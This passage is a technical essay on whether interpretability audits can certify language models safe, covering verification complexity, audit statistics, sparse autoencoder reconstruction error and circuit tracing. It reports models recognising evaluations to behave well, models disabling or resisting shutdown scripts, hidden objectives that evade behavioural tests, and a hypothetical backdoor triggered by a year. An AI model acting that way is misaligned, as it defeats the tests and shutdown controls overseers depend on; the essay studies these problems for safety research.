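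Rice's theorem doesn't support this conclusion, because it rules out a single method that works for all programs, including those that never stop. A fixed network performs the same limited series of operations on every input and then stops. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. With n ReLUs there are at most 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, and within each pattern the network is a linear function. For each pattern, a verifier can use linear programming to look for an input in a bounded region that violates a linear property. The search ends after the last pattern, so whether such an input exists is decidable.

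The neuron that causes the flawed code in 2031 is a ReLU, and it gives a simple example of the method. It outputs max(0, a + b − 1.5), where a indicates whether the year is 2031, b indicates whether the user wants code, and both can take any value from 0 to 1. When the neuron is inactive, its output is zero. When it is active, a + b is at least 1.5, and the output reaches its maximum of 0.5 at a = b = 1. The verifier can therefore find the dangerous combination without a text that contains it.

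Language models also include operations that are not piecewise linear. But the number of possible prompts is finite, because prompts have a maximum length and a fixed vocabulary, so checking every prompt would settle any precise claim about the model's response. Rice's theorem becomes relevant again only for something like an agent with unlimited memory and time.

Even a claim of completeness can take this form. An auditor can build a second network that contains only the listed mechanisms, then check whether its output ever differs from the original's by more than some tolerance. If both are ReLU networks, they can be combined into one larger ReLU network, and the same procedure applies. A proof that the outputs stay within the tolerance for every input in the region would show that the listed mechanisms are enough to reproduce the behaviour there, though the original might still use others.

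The obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Here a solution is an input that violates the property, which can be checked by running the network once. Nobody knows an equally quick way to show, for every network that satisfies the property, that no such input exists.

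The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula made of many three-part conditions, such as "x or y or not z". A single ReLU can represent one of these conditions. If 1 means true and 0 means false, max(0, z − x − y) is 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network that adds up such units can output zero only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. (A few more units are needed to exclude values between 0 and 1.) Anyone who could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT formula.

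A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be tractable for particular networks. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so a network has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Their algorithm, Reluplex, avoids checking most of them by letting candidate solutions break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairing them step by step, and splitting into these two cases only when repairs fail. They proved, for instance, that the system will always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

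### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Nobody has proved that any NP-complete problem takes exponential time, so NP-completeness alone does not show that verification does. Researchers who wanted a more definite statement used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on formulas with n variables.

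Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, used this assumption to show that no method does essentially better than working through a network's linear regions one at a time. A network with L layers, n neurons in each hidden layer and d input numbers can have on the order of n⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ᵈ regions. With only 3 layers, 100 neurons per hidden layer and 5 inputs, that is on the order of 10²⁰ regions.

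In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and so did Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponent in the new algorithms' running time grows more slowly than n. Fortnow and Gasarch point out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that this does not make the consequences of ETH false. The bound that Froese and colleagues derived from ETH is no longer supported, but it is unknown whether a much faster way of verifying networks exists.

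The NP-completeness of verification does not depend on ETH, so it still holds, as do the NP-hardness results that Froese and colleagues prove separately. One of these results is that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks that take a single number as input, as long as the number of layers can grow. Whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

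The new algorithms give auditors no practical help either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in any computer's memory. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predict that no version will ever beat the methods that practical SAT solvers already use. The result also covers only 3-SAT and closely related problems, not every problem in NP. Translating another problem into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the speedup disappears, as happens with the travelling salesman problem and might well happen with a network that has millions of weights.

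### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, illustrate the practical limits of verification. The main track had 3,373 problems, with an average time limit of a little over two minutes. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It proved that the property being checked held in 1,982 cases and found a violation in 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108.

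These numbers are impressive, but the problems are very different from an audit of a language model. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and the questions about it concern small changes to the pixels of a given picture, in some cases a single pixel. One set of problems uses vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, but the designers cut these transformers down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters to make verification manageable. Another set involves properties that must hold over a whole bounded space of inputs, which is closer to proving that a network never does something. Those networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

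The problems about text deal with chatbots that might deny being machines or give harmful medical advice. The tools verify only a small classifier with 128 hidden units, not the language model that turns each sentence into numbers for it. The guarantee covers boxes in a 30-dimensional space drawn around known sentences and their paraphrases, so it may not cover a new way of asking the same question.

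Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, and the competition includes six image classifiers trained this way. The most accurate labelled 85 per cent of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60 per cent that the label was correct and would stay the same under a tiny change in the pixels. For another 14 per cent, it could neither prove nor disprove this within 1,000 seconds.

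A proof also depends on the software that produced it. After a last-minute bug, one tool gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, but computers round numbers when they run networks, so a verdict very close to the boundary may not hold in practice. Another tool, SobolBox, samples inputs to search for the extremes of the output and reports that a property holds if the extremes it finds are safe. This search can miss unsafe outputs, and the tool's developer describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

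### Impossible, infeasible and not yet shown

Some methods cannot certify that a list of mechanisms is complete, however good the tools become. Testing the listed mechanisms does not by itself show that none are missing, and a finite random sample can show that something happens rarely but not that it never happens. These limits do not rule out other kinds of certificate. An exhaustive search, for example, would certify a precise claim about a fixed network and a bounded set of inputs.

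A language model has far too many possible prompts to search them all. Whether a search is feasible depends on the size of the model, the property being checked and the methods available, so this can change. Reluplex proved properties of networks ten times larger than any that earlier methods could handle, and the tools of 2026 can settle some questions about networks about a million times larger than the smallest in their own competition. Still, nobody has come close to proving a broad behavioural claim about a frontier model, and nobody has yet written a formula for a property like honesty that a verifier could check.

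Nobody has shown whether trained models are anything like the worst case. The hardness theorems rely on networks constructed to encode a difficult problem. Training may produce networks with enough regular structure to allow a much shorter proof, and some researchers are trying to find one using mechanistic explanations. If it does not, the aircraft networks were a fortunate exception. The claim that a list contains every *feature* is not yet exact enough to prove or refute, because the term has no settled definition.

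## The case for audits that do not need a complete list

Some researchers compare interpretability audits to medical scans, which can be worth having even if they miss some tumours. On this view, an audit provides evidence about how likely a serious fault is. It is worth doing if it finds some faults before they do harm, even if it cannot list every mechanism or certify the network.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda accepts much of the case against certificates, including the difficulty of proving that a model has no circuit for deception. But he doesn't think the problems of behavioural testing are any easier to solve, so he wants developers to combine many imperfect methods, including interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, defends a similar approach and notes that Buck Shlegeris,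 Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt have argued for much the same thing.

### How much a clean audit should reassure

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a serious fault. An audit flags 70 of the 100 faulty models, so its detection rate is 70 per cent. It also flags 90 of the 900 sound ones, a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. That leaves 840 models with a clean audit, and 30 of them are faulty. A clean result has therefore lowered the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to about 3.6 per cent. If p is the chance of a fault before the audit, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

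P(fault | clean audit) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

A flag raises the chance of a fault to 70 in 160, or 44 per cent. Most flagged models are still sound, which is tolerable if auditors examine a flagged model further before deciding whether to scrap it.

If the detection rate is only 10 per cent, the audit flags 10 of the faulty models and 90 of the sound ones, and 90 of the 900 models with a clean result are faulty. A clean result therefore leaves the chance of a fault at 10 per cent, the same as before the audit. It carries no information, however much work went into the audit, because the audit is just as likely to flag a sound model as a faulty one.

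To reduce the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to one in a thousand, with the same false alarm rate, an audit would have to catch about 99.2 per cent of faults. Nanda would be shocked if probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, gave more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar inputs in new generations of models. The case for partial audits is that reducing the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to 3.6 per cent is worth the effort, even if they cannot reduce it to one in a thousand.

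### Asking narrower questions

An exhaustive audit tries to examine everything in the model, whereas a targeted audit starts from a particular suspicion or behaviour. Google DeepMind takes its main example from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. A faulty model that does this passes as easily as a sound one, so the tests' detection rate had fallen sharply.

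Anthropic's researchers found a direction in activation space that represented being under evaluation. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent. They derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This required no list of the model's features and only a very partial understanding of its internals. However, the direction might also represent some concept linked to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour it appeared to reveal. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened here, but an auditor would have to check for it each time.

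Some targeted audits need no access to a model's internals. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script after learning that it would be shut down before it finished a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. That finding is limited to that model and setting, and the research group Palisade found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

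In a companion piece, Google DeepMind describes the aim of such work as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Suppose that 10 per cent of models are faulty, and that a method catches only 10 per cent of those but flags just one sound model in a thousand. A clean result lowers the chance of a fault only from 10 per cent to 9.1, while a flag raises it to 92 per cent. A dictionary missing most of the model's features could still be good enough to produce such flags. But Google DeepMind concedes that its approach does not solve the problem of a model that seems aligned and might be deceiving everyone, which is the case that enumerative safety was meant to cover.

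Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a 2025 forum discussion that the many people who valued sparse autoencoders as a step towards enumerative safety had good reason to be disappointed. But he doubted that exhaustive, highly accurate explanations were worth much more than vague, approximate ones. He reasoned that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague explanations should already be useful.

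Marks's example is a classifier that infers people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on their gender. He and his colleagues picked out the latents that seemed to represent gender and removed their influence. They needed neither a complete dictionary nor labelled data that isolated gender from everything else. Other researchers later got good results by deleting gendered words from the text. Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than he had thought and is less confident that the method will work on harder ones.

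### Faults that nobody has thought of

A single detection rate can hide large differences between kinds of fault. Suppose three quarters of the risk comes from kinds of fault the auditors anticipated, and they catch 90 per cent of those faults. The other quarter comes from kinds they did not anticipate, and they catch only 10 per cent of those, no more often than they flag a sound model. The average detection rate is still 70 per cent, and a clean audit still leaves a 3.6 per cent chance of a fault.

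| | Before the audit | After a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Fault of an anticipated kind | 7.5% | 0.9% |
| Fault of an unimagined kind | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Any serious fault | 10% | 3.6% |

The audit has removed most of the risk from faults the auditors anticipated, but it has not reduced the risk from other faults. Even if the auditors could catch every anticipated fault, a clean audit would leave a 2.7 per cent chance of a fault. If they measured their 90 per cent detection rate on anticipated faults and assumed that it held for all faults, they would report a remaining risk of 1.2 per cent, a third of the true figure.

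The question of coverage therefore remains, because we still need to know how often an audit detects faults nobody has thought of. We can't measure this rate directly by planting faults in a model, since whoever plants a fault has already thought of it. Auditing games partly address this problem because the auditors don't know what the other team has planted, but the planted faults are still ones that people in the same field thought of. The 10 per cent and the one quarter in this example are invented, and no experiment can yet measure the real values.

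How much this matters depends partly on what one wants from interpretability. Marks attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He expects more value from overseeing kinds of reasoning that researchers already worry about but cannot isolate with data, such as whether a model reports what it believes or what it thinks the user believes. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for finding unknown ones. If they are right, an SAE could raise the detection rate for unimagined faults above chance, though it would not show auditors by how much.

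One reader of Nanda's post suggested removing the unexamined part instead. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deception circuit hidden in the remainder. Nanda agreed that this might help if anyone could do it, but he had two worries. First, an SAE's reconstruction can carry unnoticed information through the exact values of its latents, or through latents that don't quite match their labels. Second, the 99.9 per cent would include a long tail of small heuristics, which might each make sense alone but do something unexpected in combination. Another participant pointed out that the proposal was far off in 2025, when the best explanations he knew of accounted for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of models they addressed.

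### Do different methods miss the same faults?

Defenders of partial audits combine several methods to make up for what each one misses. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls for a portfolio of different approaches that each add some confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* makes the same case for safeguards in general, concluding that all of them are flawed but that layering them can offer much stronger protection.

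How much stronger depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose two audit methods each have the 70 per cent detection rate and 10 per cent false alarm rate used above. If their errors are independent, both miss a fault with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, and two clean results lower the chance of a fault to 1.2 per cent. A third independent method would lower it to 0.4 per cent. But if the second method always gives the same verdict as the first, the chance stays at 3.6 per cent however many times it comes back clean. In between, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two verdicts on faulty models and on sound ones, the probability that both miss a fault is

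0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195

This is more than twice the independent figure, and two clean results leave a 2.5 per cent chance of a fault.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) concludes that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are less correlated with the others, even if it fails more often. In the example, a second method that caught only 40 per cent of faults but erred independently would reduce the chance to 2.4 per cent, which is better than the result from a second method that caught 70 per cent but repeated the first one's mistakes.

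The available evidence comes from neighbouring fields, and it counts against the assumption that audits fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of safeguards against jailbreaks, including two probes of a model's hidden states. Failures were positively correlated in every pair of safeguards that could be measured, largely because some attacks were hard for all of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than independence predicts, and a majority vote among five of them captured less than half of the expected gain in reliability. Neither experiment was an audit, but auditors now use language models to label latents and read transcripts, so two audits that seem separate may share a blind spot that comes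 from those models.

Google DeepMind calls its internal tools "decorrelated", and for some faults this is plausible. Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests undermined the behavioural evaluation but did not stop researchers from editing its activations. It is doubtful for other faults, such as the earlier example of a model that writes flawed code when the year is 2031 and the user wants code. A behavioural test, a probe and a dictionary may all run on the same collection of text, and if no passage combines the two conditions, all three will miss the fault for the same reason. Their clean results would then amount to one piece of evidence, and reading the mechanism from the weights would provide a second.

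### Behavioural tests and the claims regulators want checked

Audits of internals are uncertain, but Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot always replace them. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks on AI, and found none for which independent evaluators currently have the access needed to check every claim it involves. They checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text, and some of their ratings involve judgement. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for limited claims, such as bounds on bias or on robustness to specified inputs, but not for claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. In the formula above, d equals f for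 such a model, so a perfect test score is not evidence that it has no hidden objective.

The argument shows that behavioural tests leave a gap, but it does not show that interpretability can do better. Seth and Sankarapu say themselves that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap alone. Still, a deceptive model and an honest one may have identical test records but differ inside, so any internal method that flags the deceptive model more often adds information that the tests lack.

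They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer supports a specific claim, for example that a model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons, with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour
- activation patching, which swaps in activations from another input to find the components that the behaviour depends on
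- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the probe's direction or the circuit arose during that training.

An independent verifier would try to reproduce all three and publish the result either way. The probe would have to rank a random positive example above a random negative one at least 95 per cent of the time.

Seth and Sankarapu treat the three lines of evidence as independent, but the third involves looking for the same direction or circuit that the first two identified, so their mistakes carry over to it. The trial is also limited to claims that a verifier can check on a set of test examples, such as "refuses these requests", which excludes claims like "has no hidden objective". A successful trial would therefore strengthen the narrow claims that partial audits suit best, but add little support for claims that something is absent.

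If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu want regulators to ask developers to support narrower claims, rather than accept weaker evidence for the original ones. They would also revise their position if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without looking inside the models. They would do the same if the three kinds of evidence proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones.

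## What the reconstruction error contains

An SAE reconstructs each activation only approximately, and whether the error matters to an audit depends on what it contains. If it is noise that doesn't affect the model's output, an audit can leave it out. If it consists of features the dictionary hasn't learned yet, a larger dictionary should shrink it. But it could also contain structure that no sum of a few fixed directions can express, in which case a list of latents would be incomplete at any length.

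### A floor in the scaling curve

OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem in 2024, when they trained SAEs of increasing size on GPT-4's activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they fitted a formula to the error that remains once training has converged. For a dictionary of n latents, with k active at a time, the formula is

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

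The error here is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The formula's first term shrinks as the number of latents in the dictionary, n, grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. With 32 active latents, the first term is about 0.10 for a dictionary of 16 million latents, and the second is about 0.20. By this formula, such a dictionary would leave about 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, and even an infinitely large one would leave about 20 per cent. With 128 active latents, that minimum falls only to about 18 per cent.

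The researchers had not expected a floor, because a large enough dictionary can in principle rebuild anything, if only by acting as a lookup table. But the curve fitted the data much worse without one. They suggested that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including pure noise. To see how noise would behave, they trained SAEs on random numbers in 768 dimensions, as many as the activations of the small model GPT-2 have. Their fitted exponents imply that a dictionary ten times larger cuts the error by about 45 per cent on GPT-2's activations but by only 9 per cent on noise. The error from a noisy component would therefore shrink so slowly that it would look constant over any range of sizes a laboratory could train. The constant in the formula describes the dictionaries that OpenAI measured but does not prove that the error could never go lower.

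GPT-4 depended on part of the reconstruction error. When the researchers replaced the activations at one layer with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent as much computing power. This loss looks trivial on the usual scale, where the intact model scores 100 per cent and a model with that layer's activations set to zero scores 0 per cent. The dictionary scored 98.2 per cent. Zeroing the activations damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

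### Splitting the error into parts

Engels and colleagues studied the reconstruction error of publicly released SAEs for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from 300 passages of text, fitted probes on 150,000 of them and tested the probes on the rest.

Their first probe was a sum of the activation's coordinates, weighted to predict the squared length of the error. For most of the SAEs, it explained between 70 and 95 per cent of the variation in squared length, but less in the first and last few layers. This is surprising because a weighted sum cannot normally compute a square. For example, if a coordinate of pure noise takes the values −3, 0 and 3 equally often, its squares are 9, 0 and 9, which no straight line fits.

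Missing features would explain why a probe can predict the error's length. Suppose an SAE misses two perpendicular features, one that always has strength 2 when present and one that always has strength 3. The squared length of the error is 4 when only the first is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. A probe gets exactly these numbers by multiplying the first strength by 2 and the second by 3, then adding the results. Real features vary in strength and are not quite perpendicular, so the prediction is less exact, but a predictable length still suggests that much of the error consists of sparse features.

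Engels and colleagues used a second probe to predict the error's direction as well as its length. They fitted a matrix B so that Bx, where x is the activation, was as close as possible to the error. Bx explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, with lower percentages for larger dictionaries. They call Bx the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error.

They then compared dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million latents at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, all with about 60 latents active at a time. In the published version of April 2025, the FVU of a dictionary with W latents follows the curve

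FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

The nonlinear error stayed close to 0.122 at every size. Since only the linear error shrank as dictionaries learned more features, Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking part to absent features, meaning those that a larger dictionary would pick up. That leaves 0.186 − 0.122, or 0.064, of linear error that remains at any size. Their fitted curve gives the following split, as shares of the activations' total variance:

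| Latents | Absent features | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 131,072 | 6.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 25.1% |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.4% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 19.0% |

Halving the part of the reconstruction error caused by features absent from the dictionary takes about nine times as many latents. At a million latents, this is already the smallest of the error's three parts, so adding more latents would not remove most of the error.

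### What the lasting error might be

Engels and colleagues propose that the error is the sum of the missing features, a dense component that no small set of directions can capture, and the SAE's mistakes about features it does represent. The earlier two-dimensional example had the first and last of these. Feature C was missing, which contributed (−0.6, −0.8) to the error. The SAE also gave feature A a strength of 2.4 instead of 3, which contributed (0.6, 0). These add up to the observed error, (0, −0.8).

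They suspect that the nonlinear error comes mostly from such mistakes, and that the lasting linear error is the dense component. To test whether their method could tell the two apart, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, since they knew every feature in them. They then hid some latents and added known amounts of each kind of error. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the SAE's own mistakes. But the method failed when they built the artificial activations from random directions instead, so the test is reliable only to the extent that an SAE's latents resemble the model's real features.

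Other tests also suggest that the linear and nonlinear errors differ, though not by much. The length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation, as one would expect if it contained fewer missing features. New SAEs trained on each part left 59 per cent of the nonlinear error unexplained and 54 per cent of the linear error. A language model's descriptions of the new latents were also about 5 percentage points less accurate for the nonlinear part. When Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction inside the model, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the part's size, so at least some of the nonlinear error affects those predictions.

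Engels and colleagues tested whether choosing better values for the SAE's latents would remove its errors. They kept the dictionary and used a slower search to find better values for each activation. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear error barely changed. The remaining error may come from the dictionary's directions, or from the limit of about 60 active latents.

SAEs of every size reconstructed the same passages poorly. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single fixed number predicted a larger SAE's error well, although the prediction weakened as the difference in size grew. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as SAE size increased, while the nonlinear error on each token stayed mostly the same. An auditor can therefore use a small SAE to find the text that a large one would reconstruct worst, before training the large one.

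If the trend holds, any SAE of this kind with about 60 active latents would leave at least 18.6 per cent of the variance at that layer unexplained. But the nonlinear error was constant only in the middle layers. In the others it fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, and allowing more active latents also reduced it. Engels and colleagues conclude that researchers should improve SAEs in other ways besides making them bigger. Even a small reconstruction error would not guarantee a nearly complete list of mechanisms, as the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues showed.

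### Curved features and straight directions

Curvature may be a source of lasting error. Language models seem to represent some cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, as points arranged in a circle. An SAE has to reconstruct each point on the circle by adding up a few fixed directions.

Near any point, a circle is close to its tangent line. On a circle of radius 1, the gap between them at a distance s from the point is about s²/2, or 0.02 when s is 0.2. Covering the circle with patches half as long makes the gap four times smaller and takes only twice as many patches. But on a curved surface with ten dimensions, halving the width of the patches takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many. If each patch needs its own latents, enlarging the dictionary keeps reducing the error, but so slowly that the error appears to have reached a floor.

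*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 150 artificial surfaces that varied independently in dimension and curvature. SAEs rebuilt the flat ones almost perfectly. Among surfaces with seven or more dimensions, dimension alone explained 82 per cent of the differences in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature alone explained 9 per cent. But curvature alone explained 51 per cent of the differences in the error left by the largest dictionary.

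They also examined 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models that Engels and colleagues used. The error fell faster in some layers than in others as dictionaries grew, and in the larger model a measure of the activations' curvature accounted for 93 per cent of this variation. The measure also helped to predict the rate for layers left out of the fit, where formulas based only on a layer's depth did worse.

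The evidence about the floor is more limited. Zaher and colleagues could estimate it at only six layers, because most layers had SAEs of just two sizes. Within each model, the floor was higher where the activations had more dimensions and more curvature. The researchers leave open whether it would persist in an infinitely wide dictionary. Curvature is a credible cause of some of the lasting error, but nobody has measured how much of the 12.2 per cent of nonlinear error it explains.

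An audit could still account for curvature, since an auditor who recognised a circle could list it as a single item. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* similarly argues that SAE latents can still give researchers a view of more complex shapes. But the auditor would have to notice that the latents belong together, which an ordinary list of labels doesn't show.

### Whether the error does more harm than noise

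In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors were "pathological". When he replaced GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstructions, the model's predictions changed several times as much as when he moved the activations the same distance in a random direction. This suggests that SAEs were systematically losing something the model needed.

The result depends on what counts as a random direction. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. Noise spread evenly over all 768 dimensions falls mostly along directions where activations vary little, and changes there may have little effect on the model's output. For example, if a model were sensitive to only 50 of the 768 dimensions, on average only 6.5 per cent of the noise's squared length would fall in those 50.

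Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that evenly spread noise does disturb GPT-2 much less than noise with the same mean and pattern of variation as real activations. They did not rerun Gurnee's test, and their comparison was flawed because they moved each activation towards another point, which also subtracts some of the original activation and so weakens every feature in it.

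In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) corrected the flaw and reran the test on about 2 million tokens. They moved the original activation in the direction of the difference between two unrelated activations, by the same distance as the SAE's error. This disturbed the model about as much as the SAE's reconstruction did. The match varied considerably between layers, for reasons Lee and Heimersheim could not explain, so Engels and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say the gap disappeared.

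The new comparison removes most of the reason to call the error pathological, but it doesn't make the error harmless. The difference between two real activations contains the features of two unrelated texts, one set added and the other subtracted. The error does as much damage as this difference, as one would expect if the error consisted partly of features.

Small changes to a real activation hardly affect GPT-2's output until they pass a certain size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations assembled from an SAE's latents lacked this robustness, even when they were built to imitate some of the statistics and geometry of real ones. A collection of latents therefore misses something about real activations, possibly how the latents combine rather than directions the dictionary lacks.

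### Whether the reconstruction keeps what a task needs

Another way to test the remainder is to pick a task and check whether an SAE's reconstruction still contains the information the task requires. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The task was to detect prompts in which the user wanted help with something harmful.

Researchers trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of them disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. They then tested the probes on different data, which included new jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text into capitals.

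A plain linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. It ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. A probe that used a single latent did much worse. Probes that combined about 20 latents worked well on familiar data but less well on the new jailbreaks. The researchers had expected a few meaningful latents to generalise better than a probe free to use any pattern in the activations.

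The most direct evidence about the error came from training the same kind of linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar data, to about 0.95, which means the probe put roughly one pair of prompts in twenty in the wrong order. After the SAE was trained further on chat data, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039. Testing only on familiar data would have suggested that the SAE had lost almost nothing, but audits are meant to catch problems on inputs that nobody has tested.

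The lost performance could have explanations other than a single feature missing from the dictionary. Smith and colleagues also consider that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE may represent misleading cues just as well as real ones. The reconstruction might even contain enough information for the task, but the training examples may have led the probe to use the wrong part of it.

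Other comparisons mostly agree. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding SAE probes to standard probes did not consistently improve on the standard ones alone. Its companion piece, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that a lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Smith and colleagues mention one study of biology-related misuse in which SAE probes had a slight advantage. They also used their own SAE to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, a difference that a probe could have exploited without detecting harm. Fixing the data helped the plain probe too.

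Google DeepMind's team responded by giving SAE research a lower priority. For an audit that looks for a known harm, the results favour a probe on the full activations, which doesn't discard the reconstruction error. But a probe cannot replace an SAE in an open-ended search, because someone has to choose what the probe should detect.

### Error nodes in circuit tracing

When researchers trace how a model reached an answer, they can include the error in the diagram. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for doing so. The method replaces the block of neurons in each layer with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the block's output from the activation that enters it. The result is a "replacement model" whose steps are easier to read.

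On its own, the replacement is a rough copy. The largest replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers selected prompts where the original was correct but less than 80 per cent confident, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the difference between each block's true output and the transcoders' prediction. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original. They draw its computation as a graph in which tokens and active latents are nodes and arrows show how much one node contributes to another. Each correction appears as an error node.

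An error node has arrows going out but none coming in. The graph therefore shows what the missing part influenced but not what caused it. If a latent receives 3 units from other latents and 2 from an error node, 40 per cent of its input cannot be traced further back. These gaps compound over several steps. If a fifth of the influence at each step came from error nodes, only 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of the influence on an answer four steps later would come entirely through explained steps.

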